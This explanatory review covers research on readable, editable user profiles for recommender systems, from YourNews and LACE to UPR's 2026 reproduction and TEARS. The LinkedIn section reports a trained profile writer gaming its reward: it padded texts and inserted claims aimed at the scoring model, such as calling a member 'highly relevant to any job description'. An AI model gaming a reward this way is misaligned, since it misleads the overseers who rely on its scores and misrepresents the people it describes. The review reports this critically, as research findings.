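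Each participant used LACE and a baseline system for 20 to 25 minutes each, without knowing which was the new one. The baseline ranked papers by their similarity to the set and let participants exclude papers from that set. Both systems drew on 100,000 computer science papers. Participants saved the recommendations they wanted to read, and Mysore and colleagues treated each saved paper as a good recommendation.

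| NDCG | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, top 5 | 50.9 | 74.8 | 23.9 |
| Baseline, top 5 | 48.3 | 67.5 | 19.2 |
| LACE, top 20 | 71.7 | 86.2 | 14.5 |
| Baseline, top 20 | 69.2 | 82.0 | 12.9 |

Both systems improved significantly. LACE improved slightly more than the baseline, but the difference was not significant. The study therefore shows that people can improve their recommendations with LACE, but not whether readable concepts help more than a plain list of papers.

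The "before" figures for LACE also need care, because participants corrected their profiles before seeing any recommendations. They deleted 5.2 concepts on average and added 1.3. These deletions are the part of the study most similar to the removals in YourNews, but nobody measured whether they helped or harmed.

Afterwards, participants selected or rejected a concept 7.2 times on average but added only 0.7 concepts. Someone who selects "sentiment analysis" to find papers for a current project may be making a temporary choice, like the student who wants no war films for a weekend.

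### Why the results differ

Ahn and colleagues compared people who could edit their YourNews profiles with people who couldn't, while Mysore and colleagues compared LACE's recommendations before and after editing, which both of their systems allowed. YourNews looks a little better by a before-and-after measure, since students with poor lists on food contamination, except Student 3, tended to improve during the second session. The LACE study had no group that left its profiles alone, so it can't show how people would have fared without editing.

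The unit of editing probably matters. A keyword such as "coli" affects every story that contains it, including stories the user wants, whereas rejecting a concept in LACE sets aside a group of related sentences. When Ahn and Brusilovsky reconsidered editable profiles in 2015, for personalised search, they used named entities, such as people and organisations, instead of plain keywords because keywords expressed concepts poorly.

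Yet letting users edit single words can help. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Koenemann and Belkin in which people searched 15 per cent better when they could see and change the words that the system added to their queries. People who are searching can check the results against a definite need, which readers browsing recommendations often lack.

The YourNews students also worked on assigned subjects, and none had a particular interest in them. They may not have known which words were important, especially for food contamination, where medical terms mattered. The LACE participants worked on their own research and could recognise a useful paper. This difference seems likely to have helped LACE, although neither study tested it.

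The assigned subjects in YourNews also count against one popular explanation of its result. Linden (2007), in *Explicit vs. implicit data for news personalization*, suggested that people misdescribe themselves. They say they want Hemingway but read something lighter, so their behaviour is a better guide. This may well be true of many profiles, but it can't explain the YourNews result, because the students were not describing their own tastes and the annotators judged stories by their relevance to the assigned subject.

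YourNews and LACE both had small samples. Only five students used the YourNews editor for each subject, so Student 5 alone could pull down the average. NewsMe had twice as many students and found no significant difference between its versions. The evidence of harm in YourNews is therefore weaker than the large gap in precision suggests. The small sample also weakens the evidence for any advantage of LACE over its baseline.

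The measures of success differed too. The annotators counted a story as relevant even if the student had read the same news elsewhere, so an edit that pushed down repeated stories could lower precision while helping the student. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because such edits should have helped students cover more events in their reports, and they covered fewer with the editor.

In the LACE study, the people who edited the profiles also judged the results. Only they could say which papers interested them, but Schaffer and colleagues found that people may credit their edits with improvements that didn't happen. Saving a paper to read is perhaps a better test than rating it, though the editor is still the one judging. *TEARS* (2024) instead tests prose profiles with simulated edits, each based on a particular reason for changing the text.

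The quality of the profiles before editing may explain the opposite results better than any of these differences. Without the editor, over 90 per cent of YourNews's top recommendations were relevant, so editing had more room to harm them than to improve them. The LACE participants began with sets that contained unwanted papers and much weaker recommendation lists. This matches the pattern Ahn and colleagues attribute to Wærn, in which editing helps bad profiles and harms good ones.

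Schaffer and colleagues found the same pattern with films as with news. They interpret their figures as showing that people who started with poor recommendations reduced the error by 6.7 per cent, while those who started with good ones increased it by 1.1 per cent. Some of this would happen even if the edits had no effect, because an unusually bad set of recommendations is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one.

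If this explanation is right, the student with the war films should benefit from correcting her profile. But further edits, once the profile was mostly right, could easily make it worse, and she might not notice.

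## The proposal to recommend from text alone

LACE shows its users a readable list of concepts but ranks papers by averages that nobody can read. In 2022, Radlinski and colleagues at Google proposed that a recommender should describe each user in a short text and personalise its recommendations from that text alone. Two of them had already worked on a film recommender that came close to this.

### Sentences built from tags

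In *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (2019), Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan asked how much accuracy a recommender would lose if people could read and correct its model of them. Their system uses the tags that MovieLens users attach to films, such as "action" or "twist ending". It rescales a person's ratings to between −1 and 1 and sets each tag's weight to the person's average rating for films with that tag.

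A single tag is a crude description, so the system also gives weights to pairs. Suppose a viewer's ratings for science fiction average −0.5, but those for science fiction about space exploration average 0.6. The weight of the pair is its own average minus the weight of the first tag:

0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1

A film with both tags then gets −0.5 + 1.1 = 0.6, which matches the ratings. A template turns the pair into a sentence saying that the viewer doesn't like science fiction unless it is about space exploration.

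The system shows each person five such statements. It favours strong preferences that cover many of the person's ratings, and it avoids repeating what an earlier statement covers. Each statement ends with an example film that the person has rated.

In the evaluation, 122 people rated between 20 and 80 films each and later checked their five sentences. For each sentence, they saw a series of shorter versions and picked the first accurate one. Someone described as liking action films, especially those with sword fights, such as *The Princess Bride*, could drop the mention of sword fights or keep only that they liked *The Princess Bride*. The participants then rated 20 recommended films.

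Leaving aside the example films, people accepted 57 per cent of the single-tag statements in full but only 34 per cent of the statements about pairs. About a third of the time, they kept nothing except the example. Yet correcting the profiles made almost no difference to the quality of the recommendations. When Balog and colleagues replaced the rejected statements with the next best ones, the NDCG of the top five films rose from 74.8 to 75.1 (on the scale from 0 to 100 used for LACE). In a version that ignored the general popularity of films, it fell from 54.3 to 53.0. Neither change was statistically significant. One reason may be that the system did not use the statements people confirmed. Another is that the score came mostly from popularity, since recommending the most popular films to everyone scored 72.1.

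The researchers also compared a version that used only the five visible statements with one that used every statement it had generated. The version that used every statement scored significantly higher, at 78.2 compared with 74.8. A designer who cares about accuracy therefore has a reason not to show users the whole profile.

Even in the version with five statements, the ranking depended on numerical weights that users couldn't see. The statements expressed each preference only as "like" or "don't like", so two people could both read "You like comedies", one with a weight of 0.2 and the other with 0.9, and get different films. Radlinski and colleagues point this out in their 2022 paper.

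### One summary and no other input

The 2022 proposal divides recommendation into two tasks, which the paper defines separately:

- **Scrutable user model generation** starts from a person's interactions with items, such as ratings, reviews and viewing times, together with descriptions of the items. It produces a natural-language summary, within a length limit, that accurately describes the person's preferences.
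- **Scrutable natural-language recommendation** starts from that summary and puts the candidate items in order.

The condition that connects them is that all personalisation must come from the summary. Suppose the student's film site instead gave equal weight to her text and her embedding. Before she edits anything, both give a new war film a score of 0.4. She deletes the sentence about the Second World War, and the score from the text drops to 0. The embedding still gives 0.4, so the film's combined score is 0.2, which keeps it above every costume drama, since those score 0. War films keep appearing on her screen although her profile no longer mentions them, and she can't tell whether the software misinterpreted her text or used something else.

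If the text were the only personal input, the second explanation would be impossible. Two people with the same summary should also get the same recommendations, so outsiders could easily test whether a site was using only the text, as promised. This test doesn't work for some later systems, including TEARS and Instagram's interest lists, because they combine text with hidden signals.

The condition restricts only information about the user, so the ranker may still use reviews, plot descriptions or general popularity. Radlinski and colleagues consider one exception, where the system may need a viewing history to filter out films the user has already seen, because most people want new ones and a short summary can't list every film they've watched. They leave open what form this information should take and how users would inspect it. Such a filter seems fairly harmless, because it can only remove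 films from the list.

A text-only ranker would still not show the student the evidence behind her summary, whereas Judy Kay's systems would. It also would not stop the site from using the same viewing history to write the deleted sentence again. The paper suggests keeping confirmed preferences separate from unchecked inferences, as Meta's interest lists now do. Even when the text is the only input, editing it may not change the ranking. This problem arises with UPR, the recommender re-examined in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026).

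### From nine ratings to an edited summary

The paper illustrates the proposal with an imaginary viewer who has rated nine films. The viewer liked *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Persona*, *Star Trek*, *The Piano*, *The Legend of 1900* and *Kill Bill*, and disliked *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento*. The generated summary says the viewer likes dramas about unique personalities, science fiction and films about prison, and dislikes romantic comedies, films about the Second World War and complicated films. From this summary, the recommender suggests *Mission to Mars*, *The Waterboy*, *The Green Mile* and *Felon*.

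The viewer rewrites most of the summary and gets four different films. The paper doesn't link particular edits to particular films, but most of the connections are easy to guess:

| Generated summary | After editing | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Likes films about prison | Deleted | *The Green Mile* and *Felon* disappear |
| Dislikes romantic comedies | Dislikes drunken behaviour and young people's antics, but likes refined romantic comedies | *Roman Holiday* appears |
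| Dislikes films about the Second World War | Dislikes violence, unless the cinematography is great | *No Country for Old Men* appears |
| Likes science fiction | Likes positive science fiction, not dystopias, especially at the end of the week | *Arrival* and *The Iron Giant* appear |
| Dislikes complicated films | Deleted | None obvious |

A low rating for *The Hangover* could mean that the viewer dislikes romantic comedies or that they dislike drunken antics, and nine ratings are too few for software to determine which. The viewer can explain the rating in one sentence, but might need to rate dozens more films to convey the same thing through ratings alone.

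The viewer also adds that they like Pixar films but have seen them all. A ranker that can identify Pixar films can use this to leave them out, but one that only compares texts may recommend more of them.

The researchers wrote this example themselves to show what they had in mind, so it isn't evidence that a recommender would respond so well. They did try a large language model, LaMDA, on three short requests, including one for funny films about space exploration. Its suggestions were mostly sensible, although it wrongly described *Se7en* as revealing its killer at the beginning. Each request covered a single interest, whereas a profile has to cover all of someone's interests.

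### How much to put in the text

The viewer's edits lengthened the summary from 28 words to 70 after only nine films. Radlinski and colleagues include a length limit in their definition to keep checking easy, and they add that people won't bother unless they also see an improvement quickly.

A length limit forces a choice between covering every interest roughly and covering some well. The student's summary could say that she likes comedies, thrillers and documentaries, or use the same space to explain which comedies she likes. Ordinary measures of accuracy tend to favour the detailed version because they depend only on whether the films at the top of the list are good. Leaving out her interest in documentaries would hardly change the score. The paper suggests that people may want to make this choice differently, so a system should perhaps let each person decide how much accuracy to give up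 for a profile that is easier to check.

Balog and colleagues had measured part of this trade-off. Recommendations improved substantially as the number of statements rose from 5 to 15, and more slowly after that. Fifteen statements is already a lot to check, especially if people are likely to reject about half of them.

Users' wording also causes problems. People asked about their tastes often give general answers such as "I like sci-fi", and they mention actors and directors less than experts do. "Funny" means different things to different people, and "Star Wars" may mean a film, a series or a fictional universe. Search engines have long struggled with requests that say what the user doesn't want. The paper therefore suggests offering users ready-made phrases to select or correct, which may be easier than writing their own.

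Another problem is keeping the text up to date. A few searches for beaches in Hawaii could belong under "when in Hawaii", "when on vacation" or nowhere, so software that updates the summary has to decide which or keep asking the user.

The researchers knew that users of early filtering systems had edited their profiles without getting better results. They suspected that keywords were part of the reason, which fits what happened to the students in YourNews. But people in the 2019 experiment edited whole sentences and didn't get significantly better recommendations either, so replacing keywords with sentences is evidently not enough.

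### What new users can say in a minute

New users are the easiest case for recommending from text alone, because the site has no record of what they have watched. Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, asked 153 people to describe the films they liked and then name five examples. Each person also rated 40 films, half chosen at random from more and less popular films and half chosen by two recommenders.

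A language model ranked the 40 films by how likely each title was to follow the person's description. Its instructions included three other people's descriptions and favourite films as examples. Collaborative filtering ranked the same films using the person's five favourites. The table gives the NDCG of the top ten. For collaborative filtering, each column shows the result of the method that scored best.

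| Method | Random films | Films the person had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.2 | 51.1 |
| Most popular first | 62.4 | 53.4 |
| Best collaborative filtering | 64.4 | 57.7 |
| Written description | 65.0 | 57.1 |

The description did about as well as the five films, and people wrote it in a median of 67 seconds, compared with 174 seconds to choose the films. They later spent 152 seconds writing a second description while looking at their choices, but it worked no better than the first. Using the description and the films together helped little.

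These results are encouraging for text, but the margins of error are three or four points, and neither method was far ahead of recommending popular films. Some descriptions were very general. One person liked comedies because they made people laugh, which does little to distinguish that person from others. Collaborative filtering also had only five films to work with, so the experiment can't show how a paragraph would compare with years of viewing history.

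The participants also described their dislikes, but Sanner and colleagues report that adding these brought no meaningful improvement. For the written descriptions, the published scores and margins of error are identical to the last decimal place with and without dislikes. This is odd if the model received different text, so it is probably unwise to conclude much from the result. Whether dislikes help matters for editing because the student's complaint about war films is a dislike.

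### Training the writer

For people with a history, a language model has to write the summary. In early systems it did so without any training for the task, and nothing ensured that the result would help a ranker. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles*, trained the writer on the quality of the recommendations its text produced. Their method, LangPTune, works like this:

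1. A language model receives four films that a person reviewed, with the reviews and the shop's descriptions, and writes two different profiles.
2. A second model turns each profile and every film into embeddings and ranks the films by similarity to the profile.
3. The system checks how high each ranking places the film the person went on to review next.
4. Training makes the writer more likely to produce the profile with the better ranking.

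LangPTune also trains the embedding model, in alternation with the writer. In the ideal case, each round changes the probability of a profile p according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × U)

where U is the quality of the ranking and η controls the size of the change. Suppose the writer has just two possible profiles, each with a probability of 50 per cent, and η is 1. If one gives a perfect ranking (U = 1) and the other a useless one (U = 0), their probabilities become 73 and 27 per cent. Nothing in U measures whether the profile is true.

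On Amazon's film data, the full LangPTune method raised the NDCG of the top 20 from 2.31 to 4.94 with one language model, while the best collaborative method scored 5.63. These scores are low because each test had only one right answer among 10,533 items. On books, LangPTune scored 27.4, higher than the best collaborative method's 25.9. But LangPTune could use reviews and product descriptions, while most of the collaborative methods had only the record of who chose what.

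A fairer estimate of what the text costs comes from a version that skipped the profile and embedded the reviews and descriptions directly:

| Maximum length of profile | NDCG, top 20 films |
|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 3.19 |
| 128 tokens | 4.44 |
| 256 tokens | 4.82 |
| 512 tokens | 4.94 |
| No profile | 5.43 |

Recommending through a profile of up to 512 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) lowered the score by about 9 per cent. A limit of 256 tokens lowered it only slightly more, but a limit of 64 lowered it by about 40 per cent. These profiles summarised only four films. A summary of several hundred films would have to leave out much more, so 256 tokens may not be enough for a regular viewer.

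Zhou and colleagues write that most earlier studies found natural-language profiles about as accurate as existing systems, or sometimes better. But *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* reports lower accuracy for text alone than for collaborative filtering in fashion, music and films, and presents this as expected from such a compact description. The results may differ partly because the competing methods had different amounts of user history, since text does best when there is little.

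### Text written for a ranker

A writer trained on rankings could drift into what Gao and colleagues call a "secret code", meaningful only to the ranker. LangPTune penalises large changes to the writer to discourage this. In a test, 150 people read profiles and guessed which of two films each user watched next. They were right 58.9 per cent of the time with profiles from the trained writer and 54.7 per cent with profiles from the untrained one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

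The trained text was therefore still ordinary English, and about as useful to a reader as it was before training. The people whose tastes it described never saw it, so the experiment didn't test whether it was accurate. The researchers left testing edits for later work.

The published sample profiles give some reason to doubt their accuracy. One user gave *Life of Pi* three stars and praised its story, visuals and message. According to the trained profile, this user liked the film's "unexpected connections". That phrase isn't in the review, but the shop's description contains a similar one. A profile limited to 128 tokens contains almost nothing except a strong preference for Blu-ray films, though the user had only bought Blu-rays and never expressed an opinion about the format. Words like these may well help a ranker that compares a profile with product listings, because many of the listings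 contain them. Untrained profiles also contained invented details, so training wasn't the only cause.

LinkedIn, which has had a similar problem on a much larger scale, uses short texts about its members to rank jobs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe these texts in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the model that writes the texts by having a larger model predict from each one whether the member would apply for a job. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) lists several other systems that use clicks or a recommender's results to train the models that write profiles.

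The LinkedIn writer soon found ways to raise its score without describing members better. Its texts grew longer and longer, so the researchers added a penalty for every text over 150 tokens:

penalty = 0.00001 × (length − 150)²

At 250 tokens this is only 0.1, but at 450 it is 0.9, almost as much as the reward of 1 for a correct prediction. Some texts also began to include statements aimed at the model scoring them. One version, which received more reward when that model was more confident, produced a text that described a member as "highly relevant to any job description" in three fields and gave the relevance score as extremely high. Others ended with a ranked list of jobs. A penalty for writing more than one paragraph removed most of these additions.

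In a two-week trial in job search, the texts written with these controls raised applications by 1.2 per cent compared with the old hand-designed inputs. Twenty LinkedIn employees rated the factual accuracy of their own summaries at 4.05 out of 5 on average, and a language model that checked claims against their sources scored the best version at 89.5 per cent. Arora and colleagues don't give a score for untrained text, so it is unclear whether training made the summaries less accurate. They do show that the model that writes the summaries fills gaps with guesses. From a profile that contained only a teacher's current job and education, it credited the teacher with public speaking and proficiency in Microsoft Office. Such guesses may be right on average and help the ranking, but a reader would take them for facts about the person.

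Profiles that haven't been trained for ranking can also suit readers better than they suit a recommender, or the reverse. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) asked 64 employees of the music service Deezer to rate descriptions of their own taste, mixed with descriptions of other people's. Participants recognised themselves fairly well, but the profiles they rated highly produced only slightly better recommendations, and for one of the three language models, ratings and recommendation quality had no clear relationship. One participant complained that descriptions sometimes featured a genre they didn't care about because they had played a single track from it many times. Another noticed more invented details in the longer descriptions, which is another reason to keep profiles short.

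Sguerra and colleagues suggest writing separate profiles for users and for the recommender. Each text could then suit its purpose, but this would abandon the condition that Radlinski's group considered essential, because the student would read one description while the ranker used another. Her edits would affect the films recommended to her only if software carried them over correctly, and she could not check whether it had.

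## UPR and its reproduction: edits that left the ranking unchanged

UPR (User Profile Recommendation) avoids the problem of separate descriptions because the user and the ranker read the same text. Jerome Ramos and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*. UPR meets the main condition that Radlinski and colleagues set two years earlier, since the text is the only information it uses about the user. Ramos's group reported that UPR was about as accurate as standard methods and that its recommendations changed in line with edits to the profile.

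In September 2026, Noah Mamie and Laurin van den Bergh of the University of Zurich published *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*. They confirmed UPR's accuracy. But when they rewrote a profile to favor crime films instead of romance, the predicted ratings of romance, action and crime films all rose by similar amounts, so the genres kept almost the same places in the ranking.

### From reviews to a predicted rating

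Ramos's group used Amazon reviews of films and television and TripAdvisor reviews of hotels. Each record has a rating from 1 to 5 stars, a sentence from the review and the sentence's key word, called its feature. In a sentence praising a hotel's swimming pool, the feature is "pool". UPR then works in three steps:

1. It scores each feature in much the same way as Balog and colleagues scored tags, favouring strong and consistent preferences that cover many of the person's reviews, and keeps the top five.
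2. A language model (Llama 2 or Mistral) reads five of the person's reviews for each feature and writes a paragraph of up to 200 tokens in the first person.
3. GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, reads the paragraph and an item's title and predicts how many stars the person would give the item. Its training reduces the error on ratings that people really gave.

Sorting the items by predicted rating produces the recommendations. One of the published profiles mentions a fondness for Bergman and Fellini and a recent interest in films about Elizabeth I. Five master's students compared 50 film profiles with the reviews they were based on and found 90 per cent relevant, though none of the students was judging their own profile.

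The main measure of rating error is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √(Σ (predicted − actual)² / N)

where N is the number of ratings. Suppose UPR predicts 4 stars for three films and the person gives them 4, 5 and 2. The errors are 0, 1 and 2, so the RMSE is √(5/3), or about 1.29. Squaring makes the large error count for more than it would in a plain average, which would be 1.

Ramos's group also measured ranking, using a method called test-set reranking. For each person, they took only the items that person had rated in the test data, sorted them by predicted rating, and calculated NDCG from the real ratings. The table gives their results, with NDCG again on a scale from 0 to 100.

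| Method | RMSE, Amazon | NDCG, Amazon | RMSE, TripAdvisor | NDCG, TripAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular first | 1.505 | 89.6 | 1.277 | 93.2 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.925 | 94.1 | 0.786 | 96.0 |
| UPR with Llama 2 | 0.944 | 93.8 | 0.804 | 95.5 |

Matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that learns an embedding for every user and item, did slightly better than UPR on all four figures. UPR still did well for a system that reduced each person's history to one paragraph, given that the average Amazon user in the data had about 60 reviews.

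### The original test of editing

To test scrutability, Ramos and colleagues simulated edits. They picked 200 users whose profiles expressed no preference about some feature, such as comedy, and had Mistral rewrite each profile to say that the user liked it. UPR then ranked 200 items, half of them with the feature, and the researchers counted how many of the top ten had it. They repeated this with five random samples for each site, and the count rose every time.

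This is evidence that edits can work, but the edits changed nothing until the researchers allowed the rewritten profiles up to 300 tokens. They suggest that a new preference needs more room. In the sample rewrites, Mistral also often added comedy to the profile in more than one place, so a user who added a single short sentence might have had less effect.

Dislikes worked less well. When Llama 2 rewrote profiles to say that users no longer liked a feature, the count fell only slightly for the three features tested. Ramos's group attributes this to the data, in which the average rating is 4 stars and the vast majority of profiles contain no dislikes, so GPT-2 had little chance to learn what they mean. The student with the war films would have the same problem if she replaced her sentence about the Second World War with a complaint.

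### Moving a profile from romance to crime

Mamie and van den Bergh reused the original Llama 2 profiles and trained the rating model again. They had to repair the published code, which had used the test data to check the model during training. Even after this correction, UPR's RMSE was 0.952 on Amazon and 0.809 on TripAdvisor, close to the original figures, and its NDCG was 94.5 and 96.1. Five further runs with different random starting points gave nearly the same results on Amazon. (A separate comparison of input formats lists a much higher error, 1.062, for what appears to be the same combination of profile and title.)

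They then wrote three short profiles, for users who like romantic comedies with authentic love stories, romantic comedies with plenty of action, and crime and mystery thrillers, respectively. For each profile, a version of UPR that also takes item descriptions as input predicted ratings for 330 items from the Amazon catalogue, 110 from each of three genres. The changes in the table are relative to the first profile, and a negative change in rank is a move up the list.

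| Genre | Rating, romance profile | Change, action added | Change, crime profile | Change in average rank, crime profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.096 | +0.186 | +0.059 | 0.0 |
| Action | 4.008 | +0.195 | +0.066 | +3.9 |
| Crime | 3.999 | +0.204 | +0.086 | −3.9 |

Every edit raised the predicted ratings of every genre. If a user asked for crime instead of romance, romance films would still have a higher average predicted rating (4.155 stars) than crime films (4.085). The number of crime films in the top 50 items rose from 14 to 15.

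Crime gained slightly more than the other genres, as intended, but the differences between genres could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.60 for the crime profile). An earlier run with 40 items per genre gave a borderline result, which disappeared with the larger pools. A small effect in the intended direction remains possible.

Mamie and van den Bergh next looked for the step where the edit was lost. The text first has to change the numbers inside GPT-2 that represent the profile, and those numbers then have to change the predictions. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a profile's genre from these numbers. Without changing the text, they then added numbers typical of crime profiles to the model's representation. The probe's estimate that the profile was about crime rose from 6 per cent to 100 per cent. This was partly guaranteed, because they had added the same difference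 that the probe detects. But the average rating of crime films fell slightly, from 3.999 to 3.984, and their average rank moved by no more than 0.2 places out of 330, so the model could represent the change of genre without using it to choose films.

The experiment followed only one sequence of edits and used one-sentence profiles, whereas UPR was trained on whole paragraphs. A genre's average rank can also stay the same while individual films change places. Mamie and van den Bergh did not repeat the original test with 200 users, so they have not shown why it came out positive.

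### Why the order stays the same

A uniform rise is what one would expect from a model that judges the user and the film separately. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, divide a predicted rating into four parts:

rating = overall average + item offset + user offset + interaction

The item offset is how far a film's ratings are above or below average, and the user offset is the same measure for a person's ratings. In one example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe, a critical viewer, gives 0.3 less than average. Without an interaction, the prediction for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. The interaction is the part of a rating that depends on the combination of person and film, such as Joe's liking for films about shipwrecks.

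Suppose the student's film site predicts ratings from offsets alone, and her profile gives her a user offset of +0.1. She deletes the sentence about war films, and the model changes her offset to −0.2. The last column shows what would happen if the edit also produced interactions of −0.5 for the war film and +0.1 for the comedy.

| Film | Item offset | Before the edit | After, offsets only | After, with interaction |
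|---|---|---|---|---|
| War film | +0.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Comedy | +0.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Costume drama | −0.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

With offsets only, all three predictions fall by 0.3 and the war film stays on top. No wording could change this. The gap between two films is

(average + user offset + first item's offset) − (average + user offset + second item's offset) = first item's offset − second item's offset

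and the user has dropped out of it. For the same reason, everyone would get the same list, whatever their profiles contained. Only the interaction can put the comedy first.

To see how much interaction UPR has, Mamie and van den Bergh had it predict a rating for every combination of 25 real profiles and 24 items. They then divided the variation in the predictions among the three sources:

| Information about the item | Item | Profile | Interaction |
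|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 48.3% | 47.6% | 4.1% |
| Title and description | 35.5% | 48.5% | 16.1% |

The profile has a large effect, but almost entirely on how high the person's ratings are in general. With titles alone, as Ramos's group built UPR, only 4.1 per cent of the variation can come from matching people to films.

The interaction isn't negligible, though, especially with descriptions, where it accounts for 16.1 per cent of the variance and item offsets account for 35.5 per cent. Because variance is a squared quantity, a typical interaction is about two-thirds the size of a typical item offset. With titles alone, it is a little under a third. Either is large enough to change the order of some films, which may be why the original test found an effect. These interactions could still be unrelated to a person's tastes.

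### Finding one film among a hundred

Mamie and van den Bergh tested this with 200 users. For each user, they hid one item the person had liked among 99 the person had never rated or reviewed, then ranked all 100 with several methods. The position in the table is 1 if the hidden item always comes first and 0.5 if the order is random.

| Method | Average position | Hidden item ranked first |
|---|---|---|
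| Weighted matrix factorisation | 0.806 | 13.0% |
| Most popular first | 0.697 | 6.0% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.547 | 2.0% |
| UPR, titles | 0.542 | 1.5% |
| UPR, titles and descriptions | 0.510 | 1.5% |

UPR was barely better than chance with titles and indistinguishable from chance with descriptions. The descriptions quadrupled the share of interaction but didn't help UPR find the right item, so the additional interaction seems to be mostly unrelated to taste. If UPR had almost no information about what each person would like, changing the profile could hardly improve its choices.

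The test somewhat favours ranking by popularity, because the hidden items averaged 81.6 ratings in the training data, compared with 41.9 for the others. It also counts an unseen film as a wrong answer even if the person would have loved it. But every method ranked the same items, and weighted matrix factorisation did much better than popularity, so the data contained information about individual tastes that UPR did not pick up.

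Ordinary matrix factorisation had the lowest rating error of the methods that Mamie and van den Bergh reran, but it did almost as badly as UPR. Natural language is therefore unlikely to be the cause of UPR's poor results.

### How the accuracy scores hid the problem

A model can lower its rating error by getting the offsets right. *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, by Koren and Bell, reports that user offsets in the Netflix Prize data had a standard deviation of 0.41 stars and item offsets 0.48. A model that learns that Joe is a harsh critic will predict his ratings better, even if it knows nothing about which films he prefers.

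Test-set reranking ignores user offsets, but its lists contain few bad answers because people mostly rate things they chose and expected to like. In *Offline Evaluation Options for Recommender Systems*, Cañamares, Castells and Moffat warn that scores on such lists may all be close to the maximum and make users' experience look better than it would be. On Amazon, ranking items by popularity alone scored 89.6, which left little room for UPR to look worse than its competitors.

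The reproduction shows that this test depends little on the user. In one version of the model, Mamie and van den Bergh replaced the profile with other people's reviews of the item, so the model had no information about the person. This version scored 93.4 on NDCG, compared with 92.8 for the version with the profile in the same set of runs. Its rating error was higher, at 1.105 against 1.062, as expected from a model that can't distinguish generous users from harsh ones.

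Ranking the whole catalogue instead has a different fault, because the usual scoring counts every unrated item as a bad recommendation. When Cañamares and colleagues ranked the whole catalogue in two film datasets, people had not rated most of the films in the top ten. Hiding one known item among a fixed number of others, as in the test with 99 items, is a compromise between the two methods.

### The diagnosis and the proposed remedy

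Mamie and van den Bergh trace the failure to UPR's training. Every example pairs a person with an item they chose and reviewed. The training data never paired a lover of romantic comedies with a crime thriller they would have ignored, so GPT-2 had no mismatches to teach it that profiles and films should go together. In their view, the best solution to this training task is a user offset plus an item offset.

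That is a little too strong, because people give low ratings to some things they choose, and those ratings contain some information about taste. But the general point is well established. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) warns that if people decide what to rate partly by how much they like it, the error on the ratings they gave can be an arbitrarily poor guide to the error on all items.

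The paper's explanation is that the method predicts ratings rather than rankings, which is not quite the right contrast. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe the kind of matrix factorisation that ranked first in the test. It too can minimise a squared error, but it includes items the user never touched, giving them an assumed value and a different weight. It differs mainly in which items it learns from. Steck (2013), in *Evaluation of recommendations*, had similarly concluded that, in general, rating prediction and ranking differ chiefly in whether the data covers only the rated items or all of them.

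Zhou and colleagues give another reason to doubt that predicting ratings is what keeps edits from changing UPR's rankings. Their standard recommender also predicts ratings, by prompting a large language model, and edits move its rankings in the intended direction. The cause may instead be the examples UPR learned from, or perhaps the small size of GPT-2, which neither team varied in a way that would answer the question.

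The remedy that Mamie and van den Bergh propose is to keep the profiles but train the model to rank, using negative sampling. Each training example would contain an item the person chose and another drawn from those the person did not choose, and the model would learn to score the chosen one higher. In a common version of this method, the probability that the model puts item i above item j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

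where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of the two items. In the student's example, the offsets-only model gives the comedy a probability of 0.45 of ranking above the war film, both before and after her edit, because the gap between their scores is the same. With the interaction, the probability rises to 0.60.

The user offset cancels out of sᵢ − sⱼ, so learning how generously each user rates doesn't help a model trained this way. Learning which items are popular still helps, but to do better the model has to learn which items suit which profiles, which it also needs for an edit to change the ranking. Mamie and van den Bergh have not yet trained such a model, so nobody knows whether changing a profile from romance to crime would change its rankings to match.

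Their paper is less consistent about what the existing results mean. After the experiments, it concludes that editing gives users control over "how generously they are modeled rather than what they are recommended". Yet its closing section says that UPR is more transparent and scrutable, and that users can modify their profiles, "steering predictions towards a state that better reflects reality". The experiments support the first statement. Edits do change the predictions, but a person who replaces romance with crime in their profile has no reason to want higher predicted ratings for romance.

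UPR also falls short of Ramos and colleagues' own standard for transparency, which is a faithful representation of how the recommendations come about. A profile that mentions a taste for crime thrillers implies that the taste helps select the films, but it mostly sets the general level of the ratings. If the site displayed predicted stars, the student could delete her sentence, see every number change, and reasonably believe that the edit had worked.

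## TEARS and SteerEval: measuring whether an edit moves the right items

An edit can change every prediction but barely change the ranking, as happened with UPR, so a useful test has to check where the items end up. It should also cover items the edit didn't mention. If the student asks for fewer war films, those films should move down her list, but the comedies should stay in the order she likes. Researchers have tested several systems this way, though a language model or a fixed template nearly always supplied the edits.

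### Mixing a summary with a history

*TEARS*, by Emiliano Penaloza and colleagues in Montreal, starts from the proposal of Radlinski's group but drops its main condition, that the text should be the only personal input. A language model reads up to 50 of a person's ratings and writes a summary of about 170 words on what the person likes and dislikes, without naming titles. TEARS then makes two embeddings of the same person, one from the summary and one from the ratings, and mixes them:

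z = α z_text + (1 − α) z_history

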